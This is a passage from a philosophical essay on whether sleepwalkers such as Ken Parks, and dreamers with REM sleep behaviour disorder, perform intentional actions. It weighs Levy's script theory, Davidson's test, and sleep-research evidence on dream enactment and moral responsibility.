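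Levy also tests Parks's behaviour against an undemanding standard of control. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people have the control that responsibility requires if the process producing their behaviour is moderately responsive to reasons. The process must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and understandable pattern, and it must be capable of reacting to them. Levy allows that the process behind Parks's behaviour may have been weakly responsive, which means only that some reason in some possible situation would have changed its course. For example, a barrier across the road might have made him turn round. But on Levy's account his mother-in-law's pleas could not have made him stop, because a script includes no response to them. Levy's theory predicts this inflexibility, but experiments and observation are needed to establish how inflexible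 sleepwalkers really are.

One of Levy's own examples is hard to explain as the following of a script. A woman who had taken the sleeping pill zolpidem got out of bed, logged on to her email and, within six minutes, sent three messages inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. She remembered none of it. Logging on and pressing "send" are fixed routines, but writing an invitation for a particular day is not a fixed sequence of movements. Levy could say that the woman had written many similar invitations before. But if a script can be that loose, it is hard to say what sleepwalkers would have to do to show that they were doing more than following one.

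### Why waking habits are different

Waking people also rely on scripts for most of what they do. Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, reports that some psychologists estimate that we consciously control only 5% of our actions. Sprinters leave the blocks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the starting shot, although it takes 300 to 500 milliseconds to hear a sound consciously. In one experiment, people had to press a button as soon as they saw a signal. The experimenters flashed a black disc and covered it so quickly with a black ring that people reported seeing only the ring. People pressed the button about 160 milliseconds after the disc appeared, however long the experimenters waited before showing the ring, so they were evidently reacting to the disc even though they had not consciously seen it.

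Some waking lapses look much like sleepwalking on a small scale. Lumer mentions a bus driver who pulls in at a bus stop while driving his own car on his usual route. Lumer also mentions William James's example of someone who goes to the bedroom to dress for dinner and ends up in bed. If following a script were enough to make behaviour unintentional, most of what people do all day would be unintentional.

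Defenders of the middle position have two replies. One is Levy and Bayne's point that a waking driver takes back conscious control when something goes wrong, which they say amounts to a kind of indirect monitoring. The driver doesn't watch each gear change but remains ready to step in, and the sleepwalker appears to lack that readiness. This is a good reply if the facts support it, but Levy and Bayne offer rather little evidence about how sleepwalkers respond when something blocks them.

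The other reply is that people who are awake can decide in advance when a habit will start and what should interrupt it, while a sleepwalker cannot. Lumer develops a version of this reply. A sprinter forms no intention after the starting shot, but intended beforehand to run as soon as it came. Lumer also imagines a mafioso who has buried a bomb under a street and decides to press the button the moment the next car appears. When it does, he presses without forming a new intention, but his earlier intention still makes the killing intentional. Lumer applies this reasoning to most kinds of automatic behaviour, except habits that people pick up naturally. By his standard, these habits do not produce actions in the strict sense, although people can still be responsible for them.

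This gives a clear reason to treat Parks differently from the sprinter, because Parks did not go to sleep on the couch planning to drive anywhere. He did, however, expect to see his parents-in-law later that day, and a critic could say that this intention caused him to go to their house too early. Lumer can reply that the intention must cause the behaviour in a non-deviant way, and that a plan for a family supper seems to cause a drive in the middle of the night only in a highly deviant way. But this reply depends on saying what makes a cause deviant, which is the problem that Davidson raised with his example of the climber and left unsolved.

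The second reply also has a drawback. If natural habits are not actions in the strict sense, then some of what people do absent-mindedly while awake is also goal-directed but unintentional. A defender can probably accept that. The skills themselves raise a harder problem. Shepherd and Levy suggest that people may be indirectly responsible for what their scripts lead them to do, because they acquired those scripts consciously. That may be fair to a reckless driver with bad habits, but when Parks learned to drive, he could not have foreseen that he would one day do it asleep.

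Other critics argue that people can control their actions without consciously supervising them. The National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010) argues that skills, including social ones, show how much control people exercise non-consciously. Shepherd and Levy reply that this control is impressive only in the range of situations a person has practised. Their reply has some force for the stabbing, which was new to Parks, but less for the drive, in which he seems to have controlled the car about as well as most people do.

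### Caruso's objection

Gregg Caruso accepts Levy's premises and argues that they excuse far more people than Levy thinks. One experiment that Levy discusses asked people to rate a man and a woman for chief of police, one of them streetwise and the other well educated. People said that whichever quality the man had mattered more. They were sincere, and unaware that their preference for a man had determined their criteria. Levy excuses them for the sexism of their decision on the same grounds as he excuses Parks. Because the sexism was never broadcast, they could check only the made-up criterion against their values.

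Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, asks why Levy stops there. In one study, people made sentences out of jumbled words and then had to report to an experimenter who was busy talking to someone. Of those whose lists contained words related to rudeness, 67% interrupted, compared with 38% of those with neutral words and 16% of those with polite ones. None suspected that the words had affected them. In another study, parole judges in Israel granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, but the rate rose again after a food break. Caruso argues that these judges, like the people choosing a police chief, acted on an influence they did not know about and assessed only the reasons they had made up.

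Levy thinks that such people remain responsible because they know what kind of thing they are doing. He considers an experiment in which trainee priests on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Only 10% of those in a hurry stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Those who walked on may not have realised how much the hurry affected them, but they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help. This answer is reasonable for the trainee priests but works less well for the judges, whose case closely resembles that of the people choosing a police chief. Later researchers have disputed the parole findings and often failed to replicate the results of experiments with word lists, so Caruso's examples are weaker than they looked in 2015. His question still stands, because Levy himself accepts the police-chief experiment.

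The objection is stronger against the claim about intention. People who unknowingly favoured the man may deserve an excuse for their sexism, but they still chose him intentionally. Someone who is unaware of an important fact about what they are doing can therefore be blameless and still act intentionally, just as the man who flew to the wrong London intentionally boarded a plane. Levy's argument does not rule out that Parks knew he was fighting someone, even if he did not know that he was stabbing an innocent person. To show that Parks did nothing intentionally, defenders of the middle position would have to establish the much stronger claim that no description of what he was doing reached the systems he used to reason and plan.

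### Agency without intention

A defender could instead stop defining sleepwalking by what it lacks. In *Agency* (2026), Pacherie points out that philosophers usually take human intentional action as their model, and then struggle to give a positive account of anything simpler. Pacherie looks instead for the minimal conditions that simple behaviour must meet to count as agency. On this kind of approach, sleepwalkers could be agents in roughly the sense that a cat stalking a bird is, whether or not they intend anything.

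Whether a sleepwalker acts then depends on how low the minimum standard for agency is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines action as purposive behaviour aimed at changing something in the world, and contrasts it with a muscle spasm. Parks's drive easily meets that definition. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, sets a lower standard, tracing the most basic agents back to protocells, simple precursors of living cells that keep themselves going by interacting with their surroundings. If a protocell can be an agent, a sleepwalker almost certainly is one, but so is everyone in dreamless sleep whose body is keeping itself alive. We therefore cannot use that standard to decide whether Parks drove the car or only his body did.

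It is also unclear whose goal a script serves. A protocell's activity serves the protocell, and a cat benefits from catching the bird because it can eat it. The bus driver who pulls in at a stop in his own car on his day off is following a routine that is useful only when he is working. His behaviour still has a goal, in the sense that he will steer round a parked van to reach the kerb, but he does not want to stop there. If sleepwalking is always like this, the middle position is right to call it goal-directed and to deny that the goal is the sleeper's own. The patient who opened the wardrobe to look for a fox is harder to explain this way, because that patient seems to have wanted to find the fox.

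## The view that sleepwalkers perform real actions

If the patient who opened the wardrobe wanted to find a fox and believed that one was in there, then opening it was an action by Davidson's test. The falsity of the belief doesn't rule this out, since the man who boarded the plane to Ontario also acted on a false belief. Some philosophers think that sleepwalkers more generally perform actions. Williams (1995), in *Voluntary acts and responsible agents*, requires only that an action show some degree of control, and he thinks that the language of purposive action can plainly apply to someone who is asleep. His example is Lady Macbeth, who rubs her hands in her sleep for a quarter of an hour as if she were washing them. The scene shows how readily people describe a sleeper as doing something for a purpose, though a character in a play is not evidence about the minds of real sleepers.

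Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci make the most detailed case for this view, using Parks as their example. They agree that the court was right to acquit him but reject the usual legal explanation that he did nothing voluntarily. They also argue that he was partly responsible for what he did, but someone could reject this and still accept that he acted.

### Four features of Parks's behaviour

They start from three things that happen to people without their doing anything: reflexes, epileptic fits and being pushed over. Parks's behaviour differs from all of these in four ways:

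- It was directed at goals, some of which served others. To reach the house he had to drive there, and to drive there he had to find the car, open it and start it.
- It was highly coordinated. Driving takes long practice, and many people never learn it, so he could not have done it by luck.
- It responded to his surroundings. The route had at least four sets of traffic lights, and Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci think that he must have overtaken other cars and avoided obstacles. They also count getting into the house as a problem that he solved.
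- It used his own skills and knowledge. Someone who could not drive, or did not know where the Woodses lived, could not have done it.

The last feature also helps to show that the behaviour was Parks's own. He was worried about his debts and about discussing them with his family, and Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci think it very likely that he went to that house because of his desires and fears about the people in it. They contrast him with an imaginary Sam Parks, who sleepwalks because he is exhausted from work and travel in hot weather. Sam wanders out through an open door with no apparent goal and bumps into an elderly passer-by, who falls and dies. Ken Parks's life at least suggests why he drove where he did, but nothing in Sam's life explains why his body caused that person's death.

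All this is a good reason not to group Parks with people having convulsions. It is a much weaker objection to the middle position, on which his behaviour was also organised around goals. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci argue that if Parks merely moved his body, we could not explain the four features. But an action script, the practised routine in Levy's theory, would explain most of them. It would have a goal, be well coordinated, and depend on what that person had learned. An anarchic hand that seizes a steering wheel also uses a grip the patient once learned, and the patient still says that the hand did it.

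They reply that people who are awake follow scripts too, and we still count what they do as voluntary. Levy accepts that the same mechanisms may produce both waking habits and the behaviour of sleepwalkers. So even if Parks was following a script, he may still have been driving the car. Levy would answer that a waking driver is ready to take over from the script and Parks was not, which makes Parks's responsiveness the most important of the four features.

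Nobody is known to have watched Parks's drive, and Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci infer most of what they say about it from his arrival. They can safely infer that he took the right turnings and that something in him was keeping track of the lanes and bends, since a car that nobody steers soon leaves the road. But his arrival does not show that he overtook anyone in the small hours, that any of the lights were red, or that he stopped if they were. Every driver also practises overtaking and stopping at red lights, so a script could include them. A detour round a closed road would be better evidence that he was doing more than following a script, but there is no record of one. He also had a key to the house, so getting in was not much of a problem. The closest thing to a witnessed change of course came later, when the Woods children heard footsteps coming up towards them and then turning back,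 and nobody knows why he turned back.

Hirstein (2021), in *Neuroscience and Normativity*, accepts that Parks was flexible but thinks that sleepwalkers perform only well-practised routines. Since what Parks did was not routine, Hirstein argues that he probably had REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD). But Parks's age, the time of night and the use he made of his surroundings are all atypical of RBD, which counts against this diagnosis. If Parks was flexible, it seems more likely that some sleepwalkers can do more than follow routines.

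### Wants, beliefs and descriptions

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci also argue that Parks could pass Davidson's test. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A movement is an action if it is intentional under at least one description.
2. It is intentional under a description if the person's relevant wants and beliefs cause it.
3. There is no reason to assume that Parks did not want to open the door and drive the car, or that his beliefs did not cause him to do these things.
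4. Therefore, there is no reason to deny that he acted.

They add that some of his beliefs were evidently true. He took a car he knew was his, correctly believed it would get him to the house, and knew the way.

The first premise can be true even if Parks was very confused. The passenger intentionally boarded a plane, but did not intentionally board a plane to Ontario. Similarly, Parks could have made a single drive that was intentional as a drive to his parents-in-law's house but not as a drive to the place where he would kill someone.

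The stabbing, however, was a separate event and needs its own description. In another of Davidson's examples, a man walks to the dining room and trips on the edge of the rug. He walks there intentionally, but the trip is something that happens to him. Similarly, the drive could be Parks's action even if the stabbing was not. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci say that their case does not depend on the stabbing, because whatever set off the violence could not change the nature of what he had already done. That is true, but someone could accept their argument about the drive and still doubt that Parks performed the act for which the Crown charged him with murder.

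The third premise is the weak one. Having no reason to deny that Parks wanted to drive to the house does not give us a reason to believe that he did, and Davidson's theory requires specific wants and beliefs. On that theory, as Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, a man intentionally flips a switch only if he favours doing something of a certain kind, such as lighting the room, and believes that flipping the switch would be doing that. It is easy to supply a want and a belief for opening the car door, since Parks presumably wanted to get in. But for the drive to be intentional as a drive to his parents-in-law's house, he must have wanted something that he believed he could achieve by driving there, and nobody knows what that was. He may have wanted help with his debts, but that would not explain why he took a tyre iron in with him.

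Even a suitable want would not be enough, because on Davidson's view a want is someone's reason for acting only if it causes them to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He might also want a cream soda and believe that the barber sells it, but that want is not what makes him go. Parks expected to talk to his parents-in-law later that day, so he probably had a want that would fit the drive, but we don't know whether it caused the drive.

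Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci concede that the causal connections between Parks's beliefs and desires and what he did in his sleep were "clearly anomalous". They consider this irrelevant because they only want to show that he was neither deranged nor controlled by a second personality. But it matters for Davidson, who argued that the climber did not let go intentionally, since his desire and belief caused him to let go in the wrong way.

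A better reply is that we cannot observe the beliefs of waking drivers either. According to one family of theories, which includes Davidson's, having beliefs and desires is largely a matter of behaving in ways that make sense given those beliefs and desires. If so, the drive is positive evidence about Parks's mind, because the simplest explanation of his taking every correct turning to a particular house is that he knew the way and wanted to get there. But Davidson also held that we can attribute beliefs and desires only to people we find broadly rational. Choking a sleeping man who had been supporting him was not rational on any ordinary understanding of what Parks believed and wanted. The reply therefore works much better for the drive than for the attack.

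Di Nucci's argument about Parks relies on Davidson's theory, but Di Nucci also criticises theories of this kind. In *Mind Out of Action*, he argues that routine actions such as changing gear are a problem for causal theories like Davidson's, because there is not always evidence that the person had the wants and beliefs these theories require. Such evidence is surely even harder to find when the driver is asleep. The argument about Parks probably works best as a challenge to people who already accept Davidson's theory and assume that sleepwalkers fail his test.

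### Action without experience

Someone who thinks that sleepwalkers do not act could reply that wants and beliefs produce actions only when the person is conscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against a requirement of this kind. Semler is discussing what it takes to be a moral agent, and does not apply the argument to sleepwalkers. The steps that concern action are these:

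1. An event is an intentional action if it has the right kind of causal connection to certain mental states, usually beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Someone can have beliefs, desires and intentions without phenomenal consciousness, that is, without experiencing them.
3. Therefore, an individual without phenomenal consciousness can act intentionally.

Semler defends the second step for beliefs, desires and intentions in turn. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country helps to explain why she packs her passport for a trip to Zurich, even though the belief does not feel like anything to her and she may not be thinking about it as she packs. Desires are harder because wanting something often has a feeling, but Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. When Ambre intentionally raises her arm, it may feel heavy, but that feeling is in her arm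 and is not part of her intention.

Some philosophers hold that desire essentially involves pleasure. Semler replies that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, then the pleasure must be separate from the desire. This is a good answer to theories about the pleasure of getting what we want, but it is less convincing against the idea that to desire something is to enjoy looking forward to it, because that pleasure comes before we get it.

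A larger problem is that Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious people. Perhaps Kaitlyn's belief counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind. If so, it does not follow that something with no experiences could have beliefs. This matters less for Parks, who acquired his beliefs about the route while he was awake. But Semler's conclusion is about the capacity to act, which nobody doubts Parks had. The dispute is over whether he used it that night. Semler's examples are more helpful here than the conclusion, because they suggest that a particular belief or desire can affect what people do without their experiencing it.

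Semler also considers the objection that only conscious actions make someone a genuine source of what they do. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what is special about conscious actions, and may have to accept that people fail to exercise their agency whenever they do something nonconsciously. The view could avoid the second difficulty if people who pace have the background awareness that Bayne attributes to them.

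Semler still requires moral agents to have access consciousness, meaning that the contents of their mental states are available to other systems, such as memory and reasoning. Levy argues that information about what Parks was doing was not available in this way. If Semler is right, Parks's lack of experience does not by itself show that he did not act. But whatever guided him could still have been cut off from most of what he knew and valued.

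### A weaker sense of "intentional"

The view would be easier to defend if its defenders adopted a less demanding account of intentional action. On one such account, behaviour is intentional whenever the agent's own beliefs and desires guide it. The agent would not need to have a plan, be aware of what he was doing or approve of it on reflection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kieran Setiya's suggestion that in intentional action a desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour" towards its object. This would help with cases like Davidson's climber, whose desire makes his grip loosen but does not go on to control how he moves. If Parks wanted to reach the house, and that desire kept the car on course the whole way, the drive would be quite unlike the climber's loss of grip, and it would not matter much that the desire had arisen in a strange way.

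Di Nucci would go further and drop the requirement that beliefs and desires cause the action. He prefers Frankfurt's account, which he explains with the example of a driver coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the car's speed and direction and never intervenes, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene. This is a sensible account of waking habits, but it makes it harder to show that Parks acted, since Levy and Bayne deny that sleepwalkers have this readiness. It also leaves open whether Parks did the guiding or only some mechanism inside him did. The version that appeals to Parks's beliefs and desires is therefore a stronger argument that he acted than Frankfurt's account.

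The weaker sense also makes the claim easier to test. If a sleeper's beliefs are guiding the behaviour, the behaviour should change when the beliefs do. For example, someone could have told the patient at the wardrobe that the fox had just run downstairs. If the patient had then closed the wardrobe and gone down to look, that would be good evidence that a belief was guiding the behaviour, because a fixed routine would probably have continued. An observer could run this test without knowing whether the patient was experiencing anything.

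The drawback is that this view then differs very little from the middle position. Levy already accepts that mental states with content produced Parks's behaviour, and denies only that they were Parks's own beliefs. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci seem to have the stronger argument about the destination, because Parks knew where his parents-in-law lived, could have told anyone who asked, and used the same knowledge whenever he visited them. Levy's denial is more believable for the mental states that guided how Parks held the knife.

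The weaker sense also leaves out settling on what to do, which many philosophers consider essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's argument that desires and beliefs are not enough to explain action. You may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them, but you will not set off until you intend to go. Forming the intention settles the matter, and people who are awake do this all the time because they want many things they cannot pursue at once. Parks may have had a desire that guided his driving without ever having settled on going.

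Some of Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci's remarks about responsibility suggest the same conclusion. They write that Parks could not "set complex goals" or respond to moral reasons, and that his clouded consciousness made his actions "not fully attributable to him". This conflicts with their earlier use of the complicated structure of goals in his behaviour as evidence that he acted. They could reconcile the two claims by saying that Parks pursued a goal he was in no condition to choose or assess. He would then have driven to the house intentionally in the weaker sense, although he had never decided to go.

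## The view that some sleepers act on what they dream

Any reason we give for Parks's drive is a guess, but other sleepers tell us their reasons. Suppose a man punches his wife in bed, wakes up, and says that he dreamed a burglar was coming at him and that he hit out to protect himself. Defenders of the fourth position accept his explanation. They think he was trying to protect himself but was wrong about where he was and who was beside him.

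This view fits REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) best, because patients often remember a dream that matches what they did. Some sleepwalkers report dreamlike scenes too, but a sleepwalker who goes downstairs is also responding to real stairs, so the dream cannot fully explain what they do.

Davidson's test helps to say what the man did intentionally. There was one event, in which his arm swung and struck his wife, and he could describe it in at least three ways:

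- "Hitting my wife." This is true of the event, but it was not intentional, because he did not know that he was hitting her.
- "Fighting off an attacker." This is what he would have said at the time, but it is false, because there was no attacker. "Trying to fight off an attacker" could still be true, since people can try to do things that are impossible, such as opening a door that someone has painted on a wall. The blow is most likely to be intentional under this description.
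- "Moving my arm." This is true, and it was intentional if he swung his arm in order to fight. But the dream and the movement have to match. If he dreamed of kicking and his arm flew out, he did not move his arm intentionally.

If the blow was intentional under either of the last two descriptions, it was his action, and hitting his wife was something he did by mistake. The argument for the view is then:

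1. While he is dreaming, the man believes that someone is attacking him and intends to hit back.
2. This belief and intention cause his arm to move, in the way that beliefs and intentions normally cause actions.
3. A movement with such causes is intentional under at least one description, and is therefore an action.
4. Therefore, the man acts.

Sleep researchers have collected evidence that bears on the second premise. Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think someone can dream of intending to do something without intending to do it.

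### How the paralysis of REM sleep fails

*A Neurologist's Guide to REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* describes how the brainstem normally paralyses a dreamer. A group of cells in the pons, a part of the brainstem, helps to generate REM sleep and also excites inhibitory cells in the medulla and spinal cord. These inhibitory cells keep the spinal motor neurons, which drive the muscles, well below the level at which they fire.

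In REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD), the inhibition that normally paralyses the muscles during REM sleep fails, often because a disease is damaging the cells that produce it. Uguccioni, Pallanca and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep-Related Declarative Memory Consolidation and Verbal Replay during Sleep Talking*, measured how much REM sleep passed without this paralysis. The average was 48% in 18 patients with RBD and 0.5% in 10 people without it.

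Losing the paralysis is not enough to cause RBD, according to *Differentiating Oneiric Stupor in Agrypnia Excitata From Dreaming Disorders*, because something must also drive the movements. The usual explanation is that a dreaming brain constantly sends commands to move, and in RBD these reach the muscles. If so, the man with the burglar differs from other dreamers only in that paralysis did not stop his arm from moving.

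### Evidence that movements match dreams

Patients' reports support the view that people with REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) act on their dreams. *Dreaming in Parasomnias* (Fasiello, Scarpelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 41 studies of dreaming in RBD. In a series of 93 patients, researchers had information about the dreams of 67, 62 of whom had dreams associated with their episodes. Of the dreams whose content the researchers could describe, 57% involved defence against people and 30% defence against animals. The dreamer was the aggressor in only 2%. We would expect this pattern if the patients' blows were acts of self-defence.

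The weakness of such reports is that patients give them afterwards. Scarpelli, Alfonsi and colleagues (2022), in *What about dreams?*, point out that researchers cannot observe dreams and instead study what people recall of them. A violent dream that ends with the sleeper punching the headboard is also more likely to wake the sleeper, who will then remember it. Fasiello and colleagues' review includes two studies in which patients kept dream diaries for three weeks. Neither found more threatening dreams in patients than in healthy people, although one found more aggression in the dreams that accompanied movements than in the patients' other dreams.

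Leclair-Visonneau, Arnulf and colleagues (2010) studied 56 patients with RBD and 17 healthy people. They checked whether the patients' eyes moved in the same direction as their gestures, a test that doesn't rely on memory. Patients greeted someone with a hand, framed something or climbed an invisible ladder. When rapid eye movements accompanied such behaviour, 90% of them were directed towards what the patient was doing. A patient reaching up for the next rung, for example, would usually look up. There were no rapid eye movements during 38% of these behaviours, so the finding covers only part of what patients do.

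This is good evidence that the movements are organised rather than random jerks. It's less clear that the eyes are following a dream. Scientific American's *Night sight* reported the study as support for the "scanning hypothesis", the idea that the eyes in REM sleep look around the dream scene. But *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming* cites two earlier studies of people without RBD that compared eye movements with where the dreamers said they had been looking. The eye movements matched the reports in only 9 to 32% of cases, which was below chance.

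Gardner, Grossman and colleagues (1975), in *The relationship of small limb movements during REM sleep*, also studied people without RBD. They woke ten adults from REM sleep, sometimes just after a small movement of the arms or legs and sometimes after none, and asked what they had been dreaming. Judges who did not know how the sleeper had moved then rated how much physical action each dream contained, so the movements could not bias their ratings. Dreams contained more action when more of the body had been moving.

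Speech might provide more specific evidence, because a sentence can show what the speaker has in mind. Uguccioni and colleagues asked their 18 patients to learn a short news story in the evening, either about a mother who kills her baby or about a woman who eats her lover, and then recorded what they said in their sleep. Eleven spoke during REM sleep, with a median of only 20 words. Two judges compared the speech with the stories and found only one sentence that was related to the story in meaning, though not in wording. One loose match is weak evidence, especially since both stories were violent and RBD dreams often are too.

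Most movements in RBD are also much less expressive than greeting someone or climbing a ladder. *Restricted truncal sagittal movements of rapid eye movement behaviour disorder* (2022) analysed 675 movements on video. Most were simple, and only about 20% of events appeared to re-enact a dream. Even if the sleepers were acting on their dreams in all of those, the view would not explain most of what people with RBD do in their sleep.

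*Evidence that non-dreamers do dream* (2015) describes people with RBD who never recall dreams but behave in dreamlike ways during REM sleep. They may dream and forget, as the title suggests. But we can infer a dream from the behaviour only if we already know that dreams produce this kind of behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether the dream or the movement comes first

A match between a dream and a movement does not show which caused the other. Blumberg and Plumeau (2016), in *A new view of “dream enactment” in REM sleep behavior disorder*, suggest that the usual explanation, in which the dream causes the movement, may have the order wrong. Twitches, the brief jerks of REM sleep, are exaggerated in RBD. Many researchers assume that the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, produces both these twitches and the larger movements of RBD. Blumberg and Plumeau challenge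 both assumptions, pointing out that animals do not need a motor cortex for complex behaviour. When researchers stimulate certain parts of the brainstem in rats and monkeys, the animals defend themselves or attack in ways that look strikingly like RBD.

On this account, the brainstem starts the movement, and sensations from the moving limb then influence the dream. The man's arm may have flown out first, and he may have dreamed of a burglar because he felt it move.

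Research on young rats suggests how a twitch could have this effect. When an awake animal moves a leg, its brain copies the command and uses the copy to filter out the sensations the movement will cause. An article on PsyPost describes experiments in which researchers tricked rat pups into moving their limbs unexpectedly. These movements set off a lot of brain activity, as twitches do in sleep, which suggests that the brain does not filter out the sensations from a twitch. Signals from a twitching limb can therefore reach a sleeping rat's brain, but this does not show that they shape anyone's dreams.

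Blumberg and Plumeau's account works best for fighting, because the brainstem can produce defensive movements without the cortex. This counts against the view that sleepers act on their dreams, since self-defence is that view's central example. The account is less convincing for someone who climbs an invisible ladder, and least convincing for someone who speaks in sentences. There is also some evidence that the cortex is involved. Bergmann, Högl and Stefani (2024), in *Clinical neurophysiology of REM parasomnias*, review studies in which the activity of the motor cortex and the muscles was more closely coordinated in people with RBD than in healthy people. This suggests a stronger drive from the cortex, but it does not show that the cortex produces any particular punch.

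More recent work has not settled the matter. *Phasic REM* (2025) reports that new findings linking rapid eye movements to brain events involved in waking vision have revived the scanning hypothesis. But it notes that researchers have seen these movements in blind people who have no visual dreams and in an infant with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing. So the brainstem can evidently move the eyes in sleep without a dream scene for them to follow.

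*Differential motor signatures in isolated and narcolepsy-related REM sleep behaviour disorder* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the limb movements are structured simulations of defensive actions rather than random, but describes the mechanism behind them as unresolved. A review from October 2026, *Rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder as a model of early neurodegeneration*, still describes the behaviour as acting out dreams, so Blumberg and Plumeau have not displaced the usual explanation.

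The order of the dream and the movement matters because of the second premise. If the man's arm moved before he dreamed of the burglar, his intention came too late to cause the blow. He would sincerely but wrongly say that he had hit out in self-defence.

Leclair-Visonneau and colleagues suggest a third possibility, which they favour: a generator in the brainstem sets off the images, sounds, limb movements and eye movements of a dream in parallel. In that case the man's dreamed intention and the movement of his arm would have a common cause, and neither would cause the other. A defender could reply that an intention may be part of the brain activity that moves the arm and need not precede it. That may be right about waking actions, but it is hard to believe that the brainstem contains an intention about something as specific as a burglar.

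The direction of causation between dream and movement could also change during an episode. A twitch might start a dream about a fight, and the dreamer might then throw punches because of what he dreams. Those punches could be his actions even though the twitch merely happened to him. To test this, researchers would need to know when the dream began as well as when the arm moved, and a report given after waking is a poor guide to that timing.

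### Whether a dreamed intention is a real one

Even if the dream does come first, the first premise is open to doubt, because what happens in a dream is often not true of the dreamer. Someone who dreams of pestering their mother has not pestered her. The philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks the same is true of dreamed beliefs and intentions. In the dream the man intends to hit a burglar, but it doesn't follow that the man in the bed intends to hit anyone.

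Soteriou's *Dreams, agency, and judgement* (2017) compares the orthodox theory of dreaming with Sosa's. According to the orthodox theory, or belief model, a dreamer has experiences like those of waking life and forms real beliefs and intentions in response. These beliefs and intentions are usually false or foolish, but they are the dreamer's own. Bernard Williams compared a dreamer to someone who is drugged or severely drunk. On Sosa's imagination model, "to dream is to imagine", and the dreamer only imagines believing and intending things.

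One objection to Sosa is that dreams can fool us, whereas we are rarely fooled by what we imagine when awake. Soteriou develops a version of the imagination model that can explain this. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Judging and deciding are things that people do. They are mental actions.
2. Someone who imagines doing something does not thereby do it, or even try and fail to do it. This is so even if they don't realise that they are only imagining.
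3. People who are asleep cannot perform mental actions, but they can still imagine things, including making judgements and decisions.
4. Therefore, a dreamer's judgements and decisions are only imagined.

The second step is easiest to see in waking life, where someone who lies on the sofa and imagines lifting a piano has not failed to lift one. The third step explains why dreams fool us. Soteriou suggests that when we are awake, we know we are imagining partly because we control our thinking. This resembles Anscombe's knowledge without observation. A sleeper loses that control, and with it the ability to notice the loss. Soteriou compares the result to "a form of mental paralysis" together with an illusion of being active.

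Soteriou allows that dreamers have some real beliefs about what is happening in their dreams, so the man could be aware that there is a burglar in his dream. But if the model is correct, the man never decides to hit the burglar, and the first premise is false.

Soteriou sets out what follows from this model without arguing that it is true. One experiment counts against part of the general idea that dreams are imaginary. People can follow a slowly moving object smoothly with their eyes, but when they try to follow an imaginary one, their eyes move in jumps. *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming* (2018) reports that the eyes of lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, followed dreamed objects smoothly. In this respect, seeing something in a dream is more like perceiving it than imagining it. But the experiment was about images, and dreamers might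 have images like those of perception while still only imagining their decisions. Lucid dreamers are also unusual in that, as Soteriou suggests, they may have regained some control over their thinking, so what is true of them may not be true of a man who believes that a burglar is in his bedroom.

### Cowan on responsibility for dreams

If dreamers have real intentions, as the belief model implies, some of those intentions are wicked, and it seems that we could blame people for them. Many people find this absurd, and Sosa and Jonathan Ichikawa treat it as a reason to reject the model. Cowan (2023), in *Moral Responsibility While Dreaming*, accepts that this consequence follows but denies that it is absurd. He argues that if people sometimes exercise agency in ordinary, non-lucid dreams, then they are sometimes morally responsible for what they do in them.

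To show that the "if" is plausible, Cowan compares the person one seems to be in a dream to an avatar in a computer game. The dreamer controls the avatar by forming intentions, which the avatar carries out. As evidence, Cowan notes that people's dream reports often describe deciding, resisting and intending. Also, when the paralysis fails in RBD, patients sometimes make the movements they are making in the dream, which suggests that other dreamers would do the same if they were not paralysed.

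Dream reports do little to settle the dispute, since someone who only imagined deciding would use the same words. REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) provides better evidence, but only if the movements come from the dream. Even then, it cannot show that the commands reaching the muscles express a decision, because an anarchic hand also receives commands, and Bayne denies that the patient has any volition to move it.

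Cowan then argues that dreamers can meet the usual conditions for responsibility. One condition is competence, which on some theories requires the ability to recognise and respond to reasons. Parts of the frontal lobes involved in self-control are less active in REM sleep, and the sleep researcher Allan Hobson likened the dreaming brain to a delirious one. Cowan replies that this makes competent behaviour less likely in dreams but does not always rule it out. St Augustine wrote that he often resisted temptation in his dreams because he remembered his resolutions. Some people also have false awakenings, dreaming that they have woken up and are going about their usual business, and a few report that they can think rationally and control themselves.

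Even a dreamer who is never competent might be responsible in the way that a drunk can be. Cowan imagines Johnny, who gets drunk for fun and cheats on his wife, and Jimmy, who goes to sleep because he enjoys dreaming and, in his dream, agrees to a one-night stand. If Johnny is to blame because he chose to get drunk, Cowan argues, Jimmy may be to blame because he chose to go to sleep. This is hard to accept, because everybody has to sleep. Cowan answers that nobody has to take a nap just for the dreams, and that some people deliberately go back to sleep to return to a particular dream. The answer works for people who choose to sleep in order to dream, but they are a rather special case.

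The other condition is awareness. Dreamers are usually wrong about what they are doing, but Cowan thinks that ignorance excuses people only if it explains what they did. So if Jimmy would have cheated anyway, given a real opportunity, he isn't excused by not knowing that he was dreaming.

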